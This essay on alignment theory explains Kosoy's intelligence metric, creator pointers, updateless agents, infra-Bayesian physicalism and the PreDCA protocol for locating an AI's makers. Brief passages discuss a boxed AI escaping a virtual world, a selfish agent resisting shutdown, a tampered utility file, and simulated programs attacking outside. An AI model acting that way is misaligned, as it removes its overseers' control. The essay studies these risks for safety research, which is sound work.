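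An example with two processes and two universes shows how it works. The 50-bit process is the deliberation of a programmer choosing between "water" and "wait", and the 51-bit process chooses by an arbitrary rule that nobody uses. One universe has a garden, a robot and a physical programmer who deliberates just as the 50-bit process does. The other has no gardens. Each universe has probability one half. In the garden universe, utility is 0.9 if the robot waters the plants and 0.2 if it doesn't.

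If the 50-bit process outputs "water", so does the programmer, and the plants thrive. What the 51-bit process outputs makes no difference to anything, and neither process affects the universe without gardens. So the two programs differ in score only through one of the four combinations:

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times (0.9 - 0.2) \approx 0.23$$

"Water" therefore scores 0.23 higher than "wait". The shared computation had already linked the robot to the process that programmed it, so the agent did not have to search the garden universe for its own machine.

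### Supposing something false

One of the two suppositions about the programmer must be false. If the deliberation ends in "wait", then "the process outputs *water*" is a false premise, and in ordinary logic a false premise implies everything, including that the plants both thrive and die. Kosoy solves this by weighting proofs by length. The method writes the utility in binary and, for each digit, considers all proofs that the supposition makes it 1 and all proofs that the supposition makes it 0. A proof of $n$ bits has a weight of $2^{-n}$. The probability that the digit is 1 is the total weight of the proofs for 1 divided by the total weight of all the proofs for that digit.

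The ordinary argument, that the robot waters the plants because the programmer loads "water", is fairly short. A proof that exploits the contradiction must first show that the deliberation ends in "wait", which may require going through the whole deliberation. If the ordinary proof takes 40 bits and the proofs that exploit the contradiction take 60, the longer proofs shift the probability by only about one part in a million.

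This works less well if $T$ is so simple that its output is obvious. Suppose a process fills the memory with zeros. A short proof shows that it doesn't output "water", so the contradictory proofs may be as short as any others, and the digits become close to coin tosses. A simplicity prior gives simple processes a lot of weight, so we can't assume they are rare when using the metric. Kosoy admitted being unsure whether anyone had found the correct definition of logical probability.

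### What the second version repairs

The emulated brain now fares much better. $N$ still describes a brain made of particles, but it applies only to $X$. Even if the physical brain in $Y$ runs on molecules or has a few faults, a $T$ that models how it came to be programmed will still be approximately right about it, so a small violation does only a little damage. Because $D$ doesn't have to contain the machine, the agent can also care about universes in which it doesn't exist, including the one where the coin lands heads.

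In return, the designers have to define $U$ for every possible universe. The first version could use the concepts in $N$, such as particles or memory cells, but the physical universe no longer has to contain any. Kosoy shows one way around this with the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that follow fixed rules. The designers choose a way to translate any universe into a history of such a grid. They then apply the original utility function to the cells that obey the rules and score the others separately, for example by giving them a utility of zero. The choice of translation has a limited effect, since a hypothesis written for a different one can add a short converter. That effect can still be large in practice, because even a 10-bit converter would make the hypothesis about a thousand times less likely.

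Doing this for human values is far harder, because a person isn't a pattern on a grid with known rules. Kosoy returned to the problem in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, and began by acknowledging that it isn't obvious what kind of mathematical object such a function should apply to.

### The programmer as a random process

Updateless decision theory needs a decision-maker, and here the decision is which program to load. Kosoy therefore interprets $T$ as the decision process of a "precursor agent", such as the AI's programmer. The probabilities over $T$ represent the programmer's uncertainty about how their own mind works. People don't know the algorithm they use to make decisions, so even a programmer who used this metric would have to average over several possible algorithms.

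But Kosoy adds that the precursor needn't be much of an agent. The designers could include a model of the programmer in $N$, and then every surviving $T$ would contain that programmer at work. They could also describe only the hardware and let $T$ be anything that leaves a program in the machine's memory, whether that is a person or another AI. In an earlier essay, Kosoy suggested that one could even regard natural selection as making a "decision" about human DNA.

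This is a formal link from a machine to its maker, which AIXI lacks. In the notation of a creator pointer, $N$ is the description of the machine and $T$ is a probability distribution over how it came to be programmed. The link has two limitations. First, the distribution depends only on the hardware description and the simplicity prior. The metric is updateless, so it never uses the camera's images to work out which maker was the real one. A good program might do this once it is running, but the formula doesn't specify how. Second, the distribution is over whole histories. Kosoy says that a typical one is a simple universe containing a perfect copy of the machine. Such a history may include a programmer, a power station and a lot of empty space, and nothing marks the programmer as the part that matters.

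### Learning one's goal from storage

Kosoy also wanted a measure of intelligence that didn't depend on a particular utility function, so the machine gets a storage device containing a program $u$ that calculates utility. $N$ requires only that the storage hold some valid program of this kind when the machine starts. In the formula, $u$ replaces $U$, and the agent's code $q$ has to do well on average over all the goals the storage might contain.

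The stored utility function affects which copies an agent regards as itself. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 identical robots, code included, and stores one utility function in 600 of them and another in 400. Until a robot reads its storage, it can't tell which group it belongs to. Once it has read the first function, it can treat the other 599 robots with that function as places where its own decision is being made, and the remaining 400 as different agents that share its code. Kosoy calls the machine a "proto-agent" until it reads the function, because only the function settles which of its copies throughout all possible universes count as the same agent.

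Kosoy thought that this arrangement could describe agents who don't know their own utility functions, and planned to write about the consequences for metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean. But the AI has to discover its utility function by reading a file. If a burglar changes the file before the machine starts, the AI will adopt the burglar's function and will have no reason to ask whether the programmer would have approved.

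### Cartesian childhood

The second version had another weakness, which Kosoy illustrates with imaginary creatures called Snarks. Snarks produce enormous utility when they see a robot whose machine code is all zeros. They eat any other robot they see and produce enormous negative utility. Some universal machines have a simplicity prior that gives the Snarks' universe a very high probability, because one can choose a machine that assigns any positive probabilities to a finite set of computable universes, as long as they add up to less than 1. With such a machine, the metric ranks "000000…" as the most intelligent program, even though it does nothing.

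A forecaster with this prior would eventually learn that there are no Snarks. The robot can't learn this from any evidence, because its program is all zeros. That program scores best on the metric because of the effect its text has on the neighbours.

Kosoy's remedy is to use two machines. The "adult" has cameras and motors. The "child" receives the same inputs and can watch what the adult does, but it has no outputs, only a "template memory" in which it writes a program. The system copies this program into the adult when the human operators choose. Until then, the adult can run a demonstration program that makes it move about, so the child has something to watch.

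The metric now scores $q$ as a program for the child, under the supposition

$$Q(X, t(X)) = Q^*(X; q)$$

The left side is what the template memory actually contains at $t(X)$, the end of childhood. The right side is what $q$ would have written there, given the inputs that the child received. The supposition doesn't require $q$ to be inside the child, so $q$ can score points only through the adult program it writes, not through how its own text looks to a Snark. If $q$ detects Snarks during childhood, it can write an adult made of zeros, and otherwise it can write something useful.

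The child is therefore a Cartesian agent, which ignores the side effects of its own thinking and the possibility that its hardware will fail. The adult is physically part of the world, and the child takes this into account when writing it. Kosoy hoped that this version would depend only weakly on the choice of universal machine, but did not state or prove a theorem to that effect. A childhood too short to reveal whether there were any Snarks wouldn't help much. Kosoy also noticed a similar bias in the rules for logical uncertainty, and proposed an earlier stage, a "fetus" that learns mathematics before it sees anything.

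Kosoy thought the child less dangerous than an adult because it can't act. Some risk remains, since somebody might read the adult program in its memory and feel compelled to run it. As a precaution, designers could keep both machines in a virtual world and give them a prior that favours that world so strongly that they have no reason to infer the real one. The AI would then be safe unless it found an escape method that worked in a huge variety of possible outer universes. But this would defeat the purpose of a creator pointer, because the AI's makers live in the real world, which the prior discourages it from discovering.

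### Identity by origin

The programmer has a larger role in a later essay, *Identity and quining in UDT*. An updateless agent usually locates itself in the world by quining, a technique that lets a program refer to its own source code. The agent treats its decision as taking effect everywhere that code runs. Kosoy argues that source code alone doesn't give the agent enough information to locate itself.

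The argument uses a variant of Newcomb's problem. In the original, a predictor called Omega puts \$1,000 in one box, and puts \$1,000,000 in another if it expects the player to leave the \$1,000 behind. An updateless agent takes only the second box and gets the million. In Kosoy's variant, Omega ignores the player and simulates an updateless agent instead. If the player is also an updateless agent, it believes it controls the simulation, so it takes only the second box and gets \$1,000,000. But the million is already in place, so a player that considers only what its choice will physically cause takes both boxes and gets \$1,001,000.

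The programmer who built the losing agent knew that it was in a particular robot and not in Omega's simulation. Kosoy concludes that programmers should give the AI this information. The AI should consider what would follow if its precursor had produced a program that behaves in a certain way, not if all programs with its code behaved that way. A precursor here is any program that outputs another program, a looser notion than Kosoy's later one. The supposition about the precursor's output has the same form as the supposition $Q(X(T)) = q$ in the metric.

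A commenter objected that such an agent would fail to cooperate with exact copies of itself. Kosoy replied that cooperation depends on where the copies come from. If two agents have precursors that reason in the same way, one precursor's output determines the other's, and the agents will cooperate. If a copy exists by coincidence, the programmer's decision has no effect on it, so the programmer has no reason to build an agent that treats the copy as itself.

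Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, raised a problem that matters more for advanced AI. An AI with more computing power than its programmer might simulate the programmer and learn exactly which program they wrote. It would then be reasoning about suppositions it knew to be false, which the weighting of proofs is supposed to prevent. Kosoy suggested that the AI could estimate each option's value with only as much computing power as its precursor had, and use the rest to search through more options.

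No programmer could realistically write a formal model of themselves into an AI. Kosoy therefore planned a follow-up that would define a generic precursor from a hardware description and Solomonoff's prior. In a comment, Kosoy described this precursor as an average over all theories of physics that contain the specified hardware. $T$ already had essentially this role in 2014. Kosoy and Appel later returned to quining in infra-Bayesian physicalism. Kosoy has since pointed out that a self-referential definition can have more than one solution, and that some solutions might do as well on the modified boxes as the player who takes both.

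### Agents with a common origin

Meulemans and colleagues, who study agents that predict their own actions, point out that two agents may resemble each other because of a "shared creation process", as when a company makes several AIs from the same base model. Two agents may also arrive independently at similar solutions to similar tasks. In either case, what one agent learns about itself is evidence about the other.

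A simplicity prior supports this kind of reasoning. Suppose two agents each take 1,000 bits to describe separately. If the second differs from the first only in details that take 50 bits to list, the description of a universe containing both is 950 bits shorter than if they were unrelated, and that universe's prior probability is $2^{950}$ times higher. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under Solomonoff's prior an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, including any other agents there.

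In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. The 2025 agents update on what they see and treat their own choices as evidence about the other player. An agent playing against its copy therefore expects the copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. Kosoy's two agents with matching precursors also cooperate, but they do so by considering what would follow from their precursors' outputs, judged before any observations.

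This makes self-prediction good for recognising similar agents, but two AIs can infer that they will behave alike without having any model of the engineers who trained them. The 2025 theory also has no counterpart to $N$, because its agents don't need a description of their hardware. This avoids the danger of an over-detailed description, but it also leaves out the starting point from which a creator pointer would look for the AI's makers.

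### The programmer's missing utility function

Although the 2014 metric is defined from the programmer's side of the decision, it doesn't favour programs that serve the programmer, because $T$ and $U$ are separate. If $U$ counts paperclips, the most intelligent program is the one a programmer should load to get paperclips, even if every programmer in every $T$ hates them. The essays contain no rule that sets $U$ equal to what the maker wants.

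Kosoy proposed part of such a rule in a separate exchange of comments. Given a digital record of any agent, such as a brain scan or chat logs, a mathematical procedure would return the utility function that makes the agent look most intelligent. Kosoy also thought designers could reasonably give an AI their own values, or an average of their group's values, without consulting all of humanity. But in this proposal the designers choose the person and supply the data, so the AI doesn't identify its creator from its hardware.

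One could try to combine the two ideas by applying the procedure to $T$, but the procedure needs a single agent as input. $T$ is a history that may contain a programmer, the programmer's employer, an AI that wrote most of the code, or no agent at all. Someone would first have to identify which computations in that history belong to agents, and which of those agents made the machine.

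## Which programs is a physical universe running?

To find its makers in a history of the universe, an AI must first determine which computations take place in that history and whether its own is among them. Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP) provides a test for whether a given universe runs a given program.

### Why a rock seems to run everything

Pairing a physical system's successive states with a program's successive steps is not enough to show that the system runs the program, because such pairings are far too easy to find. A laptop running a chess program passes this test, but so does a rock warming in the sun. The rock is in a slightly different microscopic state at every moment. If the chess program takes 1,000 steps to choose a move, we can list the rock's states at 1,000 successive moments and pair the first with the program's first step, the second with its second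 step, and so on. Hilary Putnam made a version of this argument in 1988.

If a test counts a rock as running every program, then the rock runs the AI, the AI's engineers, and any number of imaginary engineers who wanted something else. A creator pointer that used this test would find creators with every possible wish in every rock. Searching for the program's text would also fail, because a printout of the code contains the program without running it.

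Some conclude that no observer-independent test exists. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, argues that computation is a "mapmaker-dependent description" and not an intrinsic physical process, because somebody has to divide continuous physics into a finite set of meaningful states. The paper argues against the idea that the right program would make an AI conscious. But if the paper is right, a creator pointer also needs a mapmaker, and which creators it picks out might depend on who the mapmaker is.

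Under Kosoy and Appel's test, a universe runs a program if the universe would look different had the program given a different output, as Kosoy explained to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. If the chess program had moved a bishop instead of a knight, the laptop's screen would show a different position, but the rock would be just as warm.

### Sets of probability distributions

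To apply the test, an agent has to treat both outputs as possible, even though a program without random inputs produces only one. IBP does this with infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent can hold a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent judges each option by its worst expected result under any distribution in the set.

Suppose an agent can either take 4 for certain or bet on a bit and win 10 if it is a 1. The agent knows only that the probability of a 1 lies between 0.3 and 0.7. It judges the bet by the worst case, where the bet is worth 3 on average, so it takes the 4. An agent that averaged the range to 0.5 would value the bet at 5 and accept it.

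Averaging can do more damage than one bad bet. Kosoy and Filan discuss a stream of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a pattern the agent could learn, but the agent doesn't know how the odd-numbered bits are generated. If it assumes that the odd bits are fair coin tosses when a third of them are 1s, none of its hypotheses fits the whole stream, and it may fail to learn the pattern in the even bits. An agent can instead consider a set of possible environments that leaves the odd bits unspecified. If the true environment is in that set, the agent's expected utility is guaranteed to be at least the worst case it planned for.

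An agent that is part of the universe always has gaps of this kind, since it can't contain a full description of something larger than itself. Kosoy adds that the test for running programs fails without such sets, because with a single distribution more or less every program always counts as running.

### The bridge transform

An IBP hypothesis covers physics and computation together. Its physical part is a complete history of the universe, $x$, drawn from a set $\Phi$. Different hypotheses can use different $\Phi$, describing the world in terms of tennis balls, atoms or quantum fields. The computational part is a table, $y$, that gives an output for every program under consideration. Programs that never finish also get an entry, which is harmless because nobody will see evidence about it. The set of all such tables is $\Gamma$, and most of them contain false mathematics, such as $7 \times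 9 = 42$. The hypothesis, $\Theta$, is a set of joint distributions over pairs $(y, x)$.

The bridge transform adds a third item, $\alpha$, the set of tables that the physical history leaves open. If every table in $\alpha$ gives 63 for $7 \times 9$, the history determines the answer, and the universe counts as running that computation. This notion of running is very broad. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the answer stays open only if nobody ever works it out, enters $7 \times 9$ into a working calculator or arranges 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

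Let $\mathrm{el}\Gamma$ be the set of pairs $(y, \alpha)$ in which $y$ belongs to $\alpha$. A distribution $\theta$ over triples $(y, \alpha, x)$ belongs to the bridge transform $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ if it meets two conditions:

$$\operatorname{supp}\theta \subseteq \mathrm{el}\Gamma \times \Phi$$

$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\;\chi_{\mathrm{el}\Gamma\times\Phi}\;(s \times \mathrm{id})_*\,\theta \;\in\; \Theta \quad \text{for every } s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$$

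The first condition requires the true table to be one of those left open. To check the second, take any rule $s$ that replaces one table with another. Apply it to $y$ and leave $\alpha$ and $x$ alone. Discard every case in which the new table isn't in $\alpha$ ($\chi$ does this), then drop $\alpha$ from the description ($\mathrm{pr}$ does this). The original hypothesis must already allow whatever remains. If a history leaves two tables open, swapping one for the other must not produce a combination that the hypothesis forbids. Discarding cases can leave a total probability below 1, so Kosoy and Appel allow such distributions.

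### A lamp with three states

Suppose there are only two programs. One tests whether a certain large number is prime, and the other works out whether White can force a win from a certain chess position. Each outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no, so there are four possible tables of outputs. The physical universe is a single lamp, which can be dark, red or green. The prime test controls its colour, but a quarter of the time the power is off and the lamp is dark.

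| Output of the prime test | Dark | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (not prime) | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| 1 (prime) | 25% | 0% | 75% |

The chess program's output does not affect the lamp, and the hypothesis does not limit how likely either program is to output a 1.

Suppose the number is prime, White can't force a win, and the lamp is green. If the lamp ruled out no tables, $\alpha$ would contain all four. Changing the prime test's output to 0 with $s$ would then give a green lamp with an output of 0, which the hypothesis forbids, so this $\alpha$ fails. If $\alpha$ instead contains only the two tables in which the number is prime, the only swaps left are those that change the chess result. They don't affect the lamp, so this $\alpha$ passes. If the lamp is dark, $\alpha$ can contain all four tables, because darkness is equally likely whether or not the number is prime.

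The prime test therefore runs with a probability of at least 75%, and the chess program with a probability of at least 0. Kosoy and Appel prove that, for one program with two possible outputs, the highest possible probability that the universe isn't running it is $1 - d_{TV}$. The total variation distance, $d_{TV}$, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two rows. Here $d_{TV}$ is half of 0 + 75 + 75, or 75%.

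These are only lower limits, because any smaller $\alpha$ that still contains the true table also passes. The lamp's wiring might also turn out to depend on the chess result.

The rock's relation to the chess program is like the lamp's. One could write a hypothesis in which the rock's microscopic states depend on the program's output, and Kosoy told Filan that the prior should initially allow every kind of link between physics and computation. But the hypothesis has to specify the link, and a list of 1,000 arbitrary pairings would take so many bits that a simplicity prior would give it almost no weight. This answers *The Abstraction Fallacy* only in part, because the number of bits depends on the language used to write hypotheses, and Kosoy and Appel left the exact prior undefined.

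### How an agent finds itself

An agent's source code is a program too, and the agent can obtain a copy of it by quining. Suppose the code, given an image of a red room, outputs either "raise the left hand" or "raise the right hand". If the universe would look different depending on which it outputs, the universe is running the code on that image, and the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. Nobody has to specify where the camera is or which voltages represent pixels, so the hypothesis doesn't need a bridge rule.

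To make a decision, the agent supposes in turn that its code follows each available policy, and picks the one with the lowest expected loss in the worst case. It can't suppose this everywhere the code runs. Somebody might start a copy with false memories, and an agent that takes responsibility for such copies can't trust its own memory enough to learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore apply the supposition only to histories whose every earlier stage the universe also ran, and in which any computer the agent uses has worked correctly. A general anaesthetic doesn't interrupt such a history, because the sequence of inputs and outputs resumes where it stopped. (Kosoy later applied similar suppositions to other agents' code in order to identify an AI's makers.)

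This removes the problem of the towel over the camera, in which a Cartesian agent needs only about 20 extra bits to suppose that physics changes when the pixels go black. An IBP hypothesis has to describe that event in physical terms, where the camera is one complicated object among many. Kosoy and Appel estimate that the exception would add roughly as many bits as the agent's own source code takes. If the code is 10,000 bits long, the theory with the exception starts with about $2^{-10{,}000}$ of the ordinary theory's weight, instead of about a millionth.

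IBP also lets theories about the agent's origin affect its decisions. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely. In the first, engineers build computers, and the universe runs the agent's code with probability 0.9. In the second, there are only dust clouds, one of which runs the code by accident with probability 0.001. An action would reduce the agent's loss by 1 if it is in the first universe and increase it by 10 if it is in the second. Ignoring the shared factor of one half, the first hypothesis contributes an expected reduction of 0.9 and the second an expected increase of 0.01, so the agent takes the action. The agent chose its policy in advance and didn't formally update, but it acts almost as though it had concluded that engineers built it. Hypotheses in which the code runs on every possible input usually have little influence too, since everything happens there whatever the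 agent does.

Kosoy and Appel argue that AIXI could not learn all this from experience, even though Solomonoff's prior covers every computable hypothesis. The physicalist way of weighing hypotheses refers to the agent's own source code, and AIXI, being uncomputable, has no finite code. Kosoy later told Filan that a Cartesian agent with access to a computer might get around this if the computer could run a short version of the agent. An intelligent IBP agent has the opposite bias and starts out giving very little weight to a sharp boundary between itself and the world. Kosoy and Appel proved that their theory agrees with the ordinary one when such a boundary exists and nothing outside it simulates the agent. They had not proved how quickly an IBP agent learns.

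### Why more computation can't be bad

An IBP agent's loss depends on which programs the universe runs and what they output. If the agent wants paperclips, it wants the universe to run a computation of physics in which there are paperclips, and it doesn't distinguish simulated paperclips from ordinary ones. Defining goals this way is useful for alignment because a person's goals and an AI's can refer to the same things even though the person has eyes and the AI has cameras.

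But the test gives only lower limits on what is running, which restricts the goals an agent can act on. Suppose a program simulates a person in agony, and the agent's loss is 10 if the universe runs that program and 0 otherwise. The agent can never rule out that the program is running. Because it plans for the worst case, it expects a loss of 10 whatever it does, so it has no reason to prevent the suffering. Under this restriction, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, running more programs can never make things worse if the programs' outputs are held fixed.

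For instance, if an agent cares only about seeing a red room and a green room, it must rank seeing neither as the worst outcome and seeing both as the best. A selfish agent must regard its own death as the worst outcome, which makes it harder to shut down. It also can never count extra copies of itself against a plan. The principle also rules out safety schemes in which two AIs with directly opposed goals debate, since both would have to welcome more computation.

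The restriction exists because it may be possible to describe the world in finer detail. A description in terms of tennis balls may leave out computations that a description in terms of atoms would include, and something smaller than quantum fields may be running programs that physicists know nothing about. Kosoy and Appel wanted a more detailed description to narrow down the possibilities that a coarse description leaves open, without contradicting the coarse description.

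People can easily imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing, so this is a serious problem for an AI that is supposed to adopt their preferences. Kosoy and Appel thought the most likely explanation was that humans are not perfect physicalists. They also suggested that an agent who seems to prefer death to misery may have a prior that allows for an afterlife, or that we should accept the strange conclusions.

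In practice, they thought, the resulting misalignment might be mild. The AI would choose wrongly between destroying everything and creating something even worse, but it would face that choice only if something else had already gone badly wrong. They noticed an exception for an AI with several users, which might try to please them all by creating a separate world for each. The world it made for Alice might contain atrocities against Bob. A creator pointer could easily produce this situation, because most computers have more than one maker.

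### The conservative version

Kosoy later proposed a repair called the conservative bridge transform. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives the definitions and proofs. The transform keeps only the cases allowed by $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ in which $\alpha$ is as large as possible, meaning that the universe runs as few programs as it can. It then adds the swapped and mixed versions needed to keep the result consistent. In effect, a program runs only if the hypothesis gives a reason why it must. In the lamp universe, the prime test now runs with probability exactly 75%, and the chess program doesn't run.

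An agent can now act on a preference for the agony program not to run. It can also use rough heuristics to learn something about a person without simulating them in detail, which could help an AI that has to study its makers. The 2025 work proves that the conservative transform always produces a valid hypothesis, meaning one that assigns certainty to a program's output only if the universe runs that program. Applying the transform to an already valid hypothesis leaves it unchanged.

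Kosoy and Appel considered a similar repair in 2021 but worried that it would interfere with learning, because coarse and fine descriptions could contradict each other. Suppose a closer look shows that the dark lamp hums if White can force a win and is silent otherwise. The coarse description implied that the chess program wasn't running, but the finer one implies that it sometimes is. Kosoy still thinks an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't. An AI might therefore become sure that it has found one of its makers without ever being sure that it has found them all.

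### Counting copies

The bridge transform doesn't count how many times a universe runs a program. Kosoy argued to Filan that no clear number exists. Two servers running an AI in separate rooms look like two copies of it, and perhaps they still do side by side. But if a single server computes every byte twice to guard against cosmic ray errors, or just has thicker wires, it becomes unclear what counts as a separate copy. IBP distinguishes a copy that sees a red room from one that sees a green room, but the number of identical copies has no meaning, so nobody can gain influence over an IBP agent just by running more identical copies of it.

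Martín Soto, an alignment researcher, objects that many people care how many copies of a life exist. Someone may believe that two identical happy lives are better than one, and an IBP agent can't represent that preference. Even if Kosoy is right about the philosophy, users will probably keep their intuitions, and an AI that serves them will have to deal with the conflict.

Copying can also affect what a typical agent remembers. In another of Kosoy's examples, every robot in a population takes the same actions. Action $c$ puts each robot in state 0 or state 1 at random. Action $a$ duplicates every robot in state 0, and action $b$ duplicates every robot in state 1. If the robots alternate $c$ and $a$, a randomly chosen one will remember $c$ leading to state 0 about two-thirds of the time. If they alternate $c$ and $b$, the fraction is about a third. The odds depend on what the robots do afterwards,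 so no ordinary hypothesis about the environment is right in both cases. Kosoy argues that an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can cover both cases, and that it works for any fixed way of weighting the copies.

### Information without execution

Soto also argues that the test doesn't detect whether a program is running. In Soto's example, one program looks for a model of a formal theory, which would prove the theory consistent, and another tries to derive a contradiction from it. If either succeeds, the other can't. Suppose a computer runs only the first. An AI that understands logic will conclude that if the second program's result had been different, the first's would have been too, and the computer would have looked different. The test therefore counts both programs as running.

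The same effect occurs in the lamp example with two programs that always finish. If the chess program is replaced with one that looks for a factor of the large number, exactly one of the two programs can output a 1, so only two tables remain possible. A red or green lamp leaves just one of them, and the factor search counts as running with a probability of at least 75%, even though only the prime test is connected to the lamp.

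Soto says that Kosoy has acknowledged that the test finds which outputs the universe contains information about. Soto thinks this follows so naturally from the framework that correcting it would take a theoretical breakthrough. Kosoy's later version keeps this feature and requires that if a program runs, every logically equivalent program runs too.

This may be harmless in arithmetic, but it matters more when the programs are people. Suppose an insurer has a formula that provably gives the same answer as Anna's deliberation about whether to renew her policy. The test finds that deliberation in the insurer's office, even if nobody there is deliberating. An AI looking for its makers might likewise mistake a sufficiently good forecast of them for the makers themselves. The danger is smaller if the AI looks for a whole person rather than a single decision, because a formula that matched Anna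 on every question might have to do something much like her thinking.

The agent's own knowledge raises a related problem. If a hypothesis includes a mathematical fact as certain, the transform treats that fact as settled by every physical history, so which programs are running seems to depend on what the agent believes. Kosoy and Appel answer that the agent is part of the universe, so once it learns the fact, the universe contains a record of it. Another agent who knows that the first is rational should agree. They left a formal treatment for later, and Kosoy has conjectured that IBP agents in the same universe will tend to agree. Kosoy has since renamed the theory formal computational realism, which is closer to the terms academic philosophers use. Kosoy adds that the theory can even be seen as a rejection of physicalism, since it holds that a physical theory has no meaning without beliefs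 about computation.

### Quantum physics and learning

The lamp is always in one definite state, but the real universe is quantum, and a wavefunction isn't a probability distribution over definite states. Kosoy's solution gives every measurable quantity a value, with the probabilities quantum theory prescribes, and leaves the correlations between different quantities completely open. The agent then plans for the worst case, which under the monotonicity principle is the one in which the universe runs the fewest computations. Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that this seemed to reproduce the usual predictions of quantum mechanics, though the proof was still a sketch. Kosoy now considers the problem solved.

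Kosoy has also defined what it would mean for an IBP agent to learn. In general, the agent can't learn physics by trial and error, because some errors are irreversible. But with enough computing power it can learn what programs output, provided that running them has no important side effects. Kosoy's agent therefore has a Simulator, which can run any program, and a Learner, which decides what to run. After a training period of length $\tau$, the Learner writes a program for a Controller, the only part with sensors and motors. The Learner and Controller resemble the child and adult machines of 2014, except that the Learner, unlike the child, can't watch the outside world.

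Let $L_\tau$ be the agent's loss after training for time $\tau$, and let $L^*_\tau$ be the lowest loss that the Learner could have achieved by changing its behaviour at that point. In simplified form, Kosoy requires

$$\sum_{\tau < N} \big(L_\tau - L^*_\tau\big) \;\le\; \sum_{\tau < N} p_\tau\,\epsilon(\Theta, N)$$

Here $\Theta$ is a hypothesis about mathematics, $p_\tau$ is the probability that the universe contains the agent, and $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. Without $p_\tau$, an agent with a one-in-a-million chance of existing could behave terribly and still meet the standard, since its mistakes would hardly affect the average.

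The definition is designed to ignore the side effects of running programs on the Simulator, although one of those programs might be a suffering mind or an AI with its own plans. Kosoy argues that such a program would be unlikely to figure out how to attack the outside world, because nothing inside the agent receives outside observations during training.

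## Who counts as a creator, and who counts as the user

The bridge transform gives an AI a list of the programs that a universe runs. Most of these programs have no goals, and most of the ones with goals played no part in building the AI. In 2022, Kosoy proposed PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), a protocol for narrowing the list to the people the AI should serve.

The AI goes through three stages under each hypothesis about the universe. In detection, it looks for agents that could have prevented it from existing, which Kosoy calls its precursors. In classification, it separates the humans among them from animals, earlier AIs and anything stranger. A hostile precursor is a reason to discard the whole hypothesis. In assistance, it works out what the human precursors want and acts on some combination of their wishes.

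Kosoy later renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation, and then Computational Superimitation. The version in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of the research programme behind it, looks for a single user instead of serving every human precursor. Both versions define what the AI should maximise without giving a procedure that a computer could follow. Kosoy hopes a practical algorithm could approximate the result without listing every agent in every possible universe, but nobody has written one.

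### Telling agents from other programs

Before the AI can look for precursors, it has to know which programs are agents. Kosoy's measure depends on how hard it would be to match a program's results by luck. For a given goal, the AI calculates what fraction of random policies would do at least as well as the program. A smaller fraction gives a higher score, and the AI then subtracts a penalty equal to the number of bits needed to state the goal. If one random policy in a million would keep a lawn as green as a gardener does, the gardener scores about 20 bits. If the goal takes 8 bits to state, the final score is 12. A table would score high on the goal of being exactly that table, but stating this goal would require describing the whole table, and the penalty would cancel the gain.

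In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy combines this measure with the bridge transform to get an "agent detector", which takes a hypothesis about a universe and returns the agents in it. The detector is also meant to determine the boundary between a person and their environment. A person's inputs might start at the retina or at the surface of the brain, and silent inner speech might or might not count as an output. If designers attached sensors to somebody's muscles and told the AI to serve whatever produced the signals, it might serve the sensors instead of the person. With a detector, nobody has to specify the boundary by hand, though Kosoy doesn't know where it would fall for a human.

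Agents that use tools must meet a further condition. If an agent appears to have multiplied two numbers on a computer, the universe must contain that multiplication as well as the agent's own code. Kosoy thinks this condition is necessary but perhaps not sufficient, because it doesn't establish that the multiplication caused what the agent saw.

Google DeepMind (2022) proposed a different test, in which agents are systems that adapt their behaviour when the effects of their actions change. The essay *agency from a causal perspective* gives the example of Mr Jones, who runs a sprinkler to keep his lawn green. If the lawn stayed green without watering, he would probably leave the sprinkler off, whereas a timer would start it regardless. This test doesn't require choosing a distribution of random policies, which Kosoy's scores may depend on heavily. But it is an experiment, and an AI can't experiment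 on people who built it years ago. It would have to run the experiment inside its hypothesis by supposing that the past had gone differently, as Kosoy's definition of a precursor also requires.

### The precursor test

Let $G$ be the AI's program, and let $H$ be another agent that exists if the hypothesis $\Theta$ is true. $H$ is a precursor of $G$ if there is some policy $\sigma$ for $H$ such that

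$$\Theta \text{ with } H \text{ following } \sigma \;\Rightarrow\; G \text{ never runs}$$

A policy specifies what an agent would do in every situation, so $\sigma$ can include any action that was open to $H$ over a lifetime, regardless of what $H$ actually did or meant to do.

Suppose a company builds a household AI, and the program runs for the first time in the home of the buyer who ordered it.

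| Agent | A policy under which the program never runs | Helped to build it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lead programmer | Delete the code and every backup | Yes |
| Chip engineer | Hide a fault in the chip that corrupts the program | Yes |
| The programmer's grandmother | Have no children | No |
| An earlier AI that wrote some of the code | Write different code | Yes |
| Buyer | Never switch the machine on | No |
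| Stranger who could have cut the power | Keep cutting it until the company gives up | No |

All six are precursors, although only three of them helped to build the AI, and one of those three is itself an AI. The stranger counts because the definition requires only that some policy available to them would have kept the program from running. A single power cut wouldn't be enough, since the program would still run an hour later, but a determined stranger has plenty of more destructive options.

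Like the grandmother, the programmer's other ancestors qualify. Ten generations of them fill 2,046 places in the family tree, and any of those ancestors could have stayed childless. Thirty generations fill more than two billion places. That is more places than there were people alive at the time, which means many ancestors must appear more than once.

The number grows further because $G$ is an exact program. If the company trained it from random starting values, almost any earlier disturbance could have changed those values and therefore the program. A medieval farmer who took another road to market might have changed it centuries later. Kosoy accepts that the human precursors could include everyone who has ever lived, and perhaps some earlier hominids.

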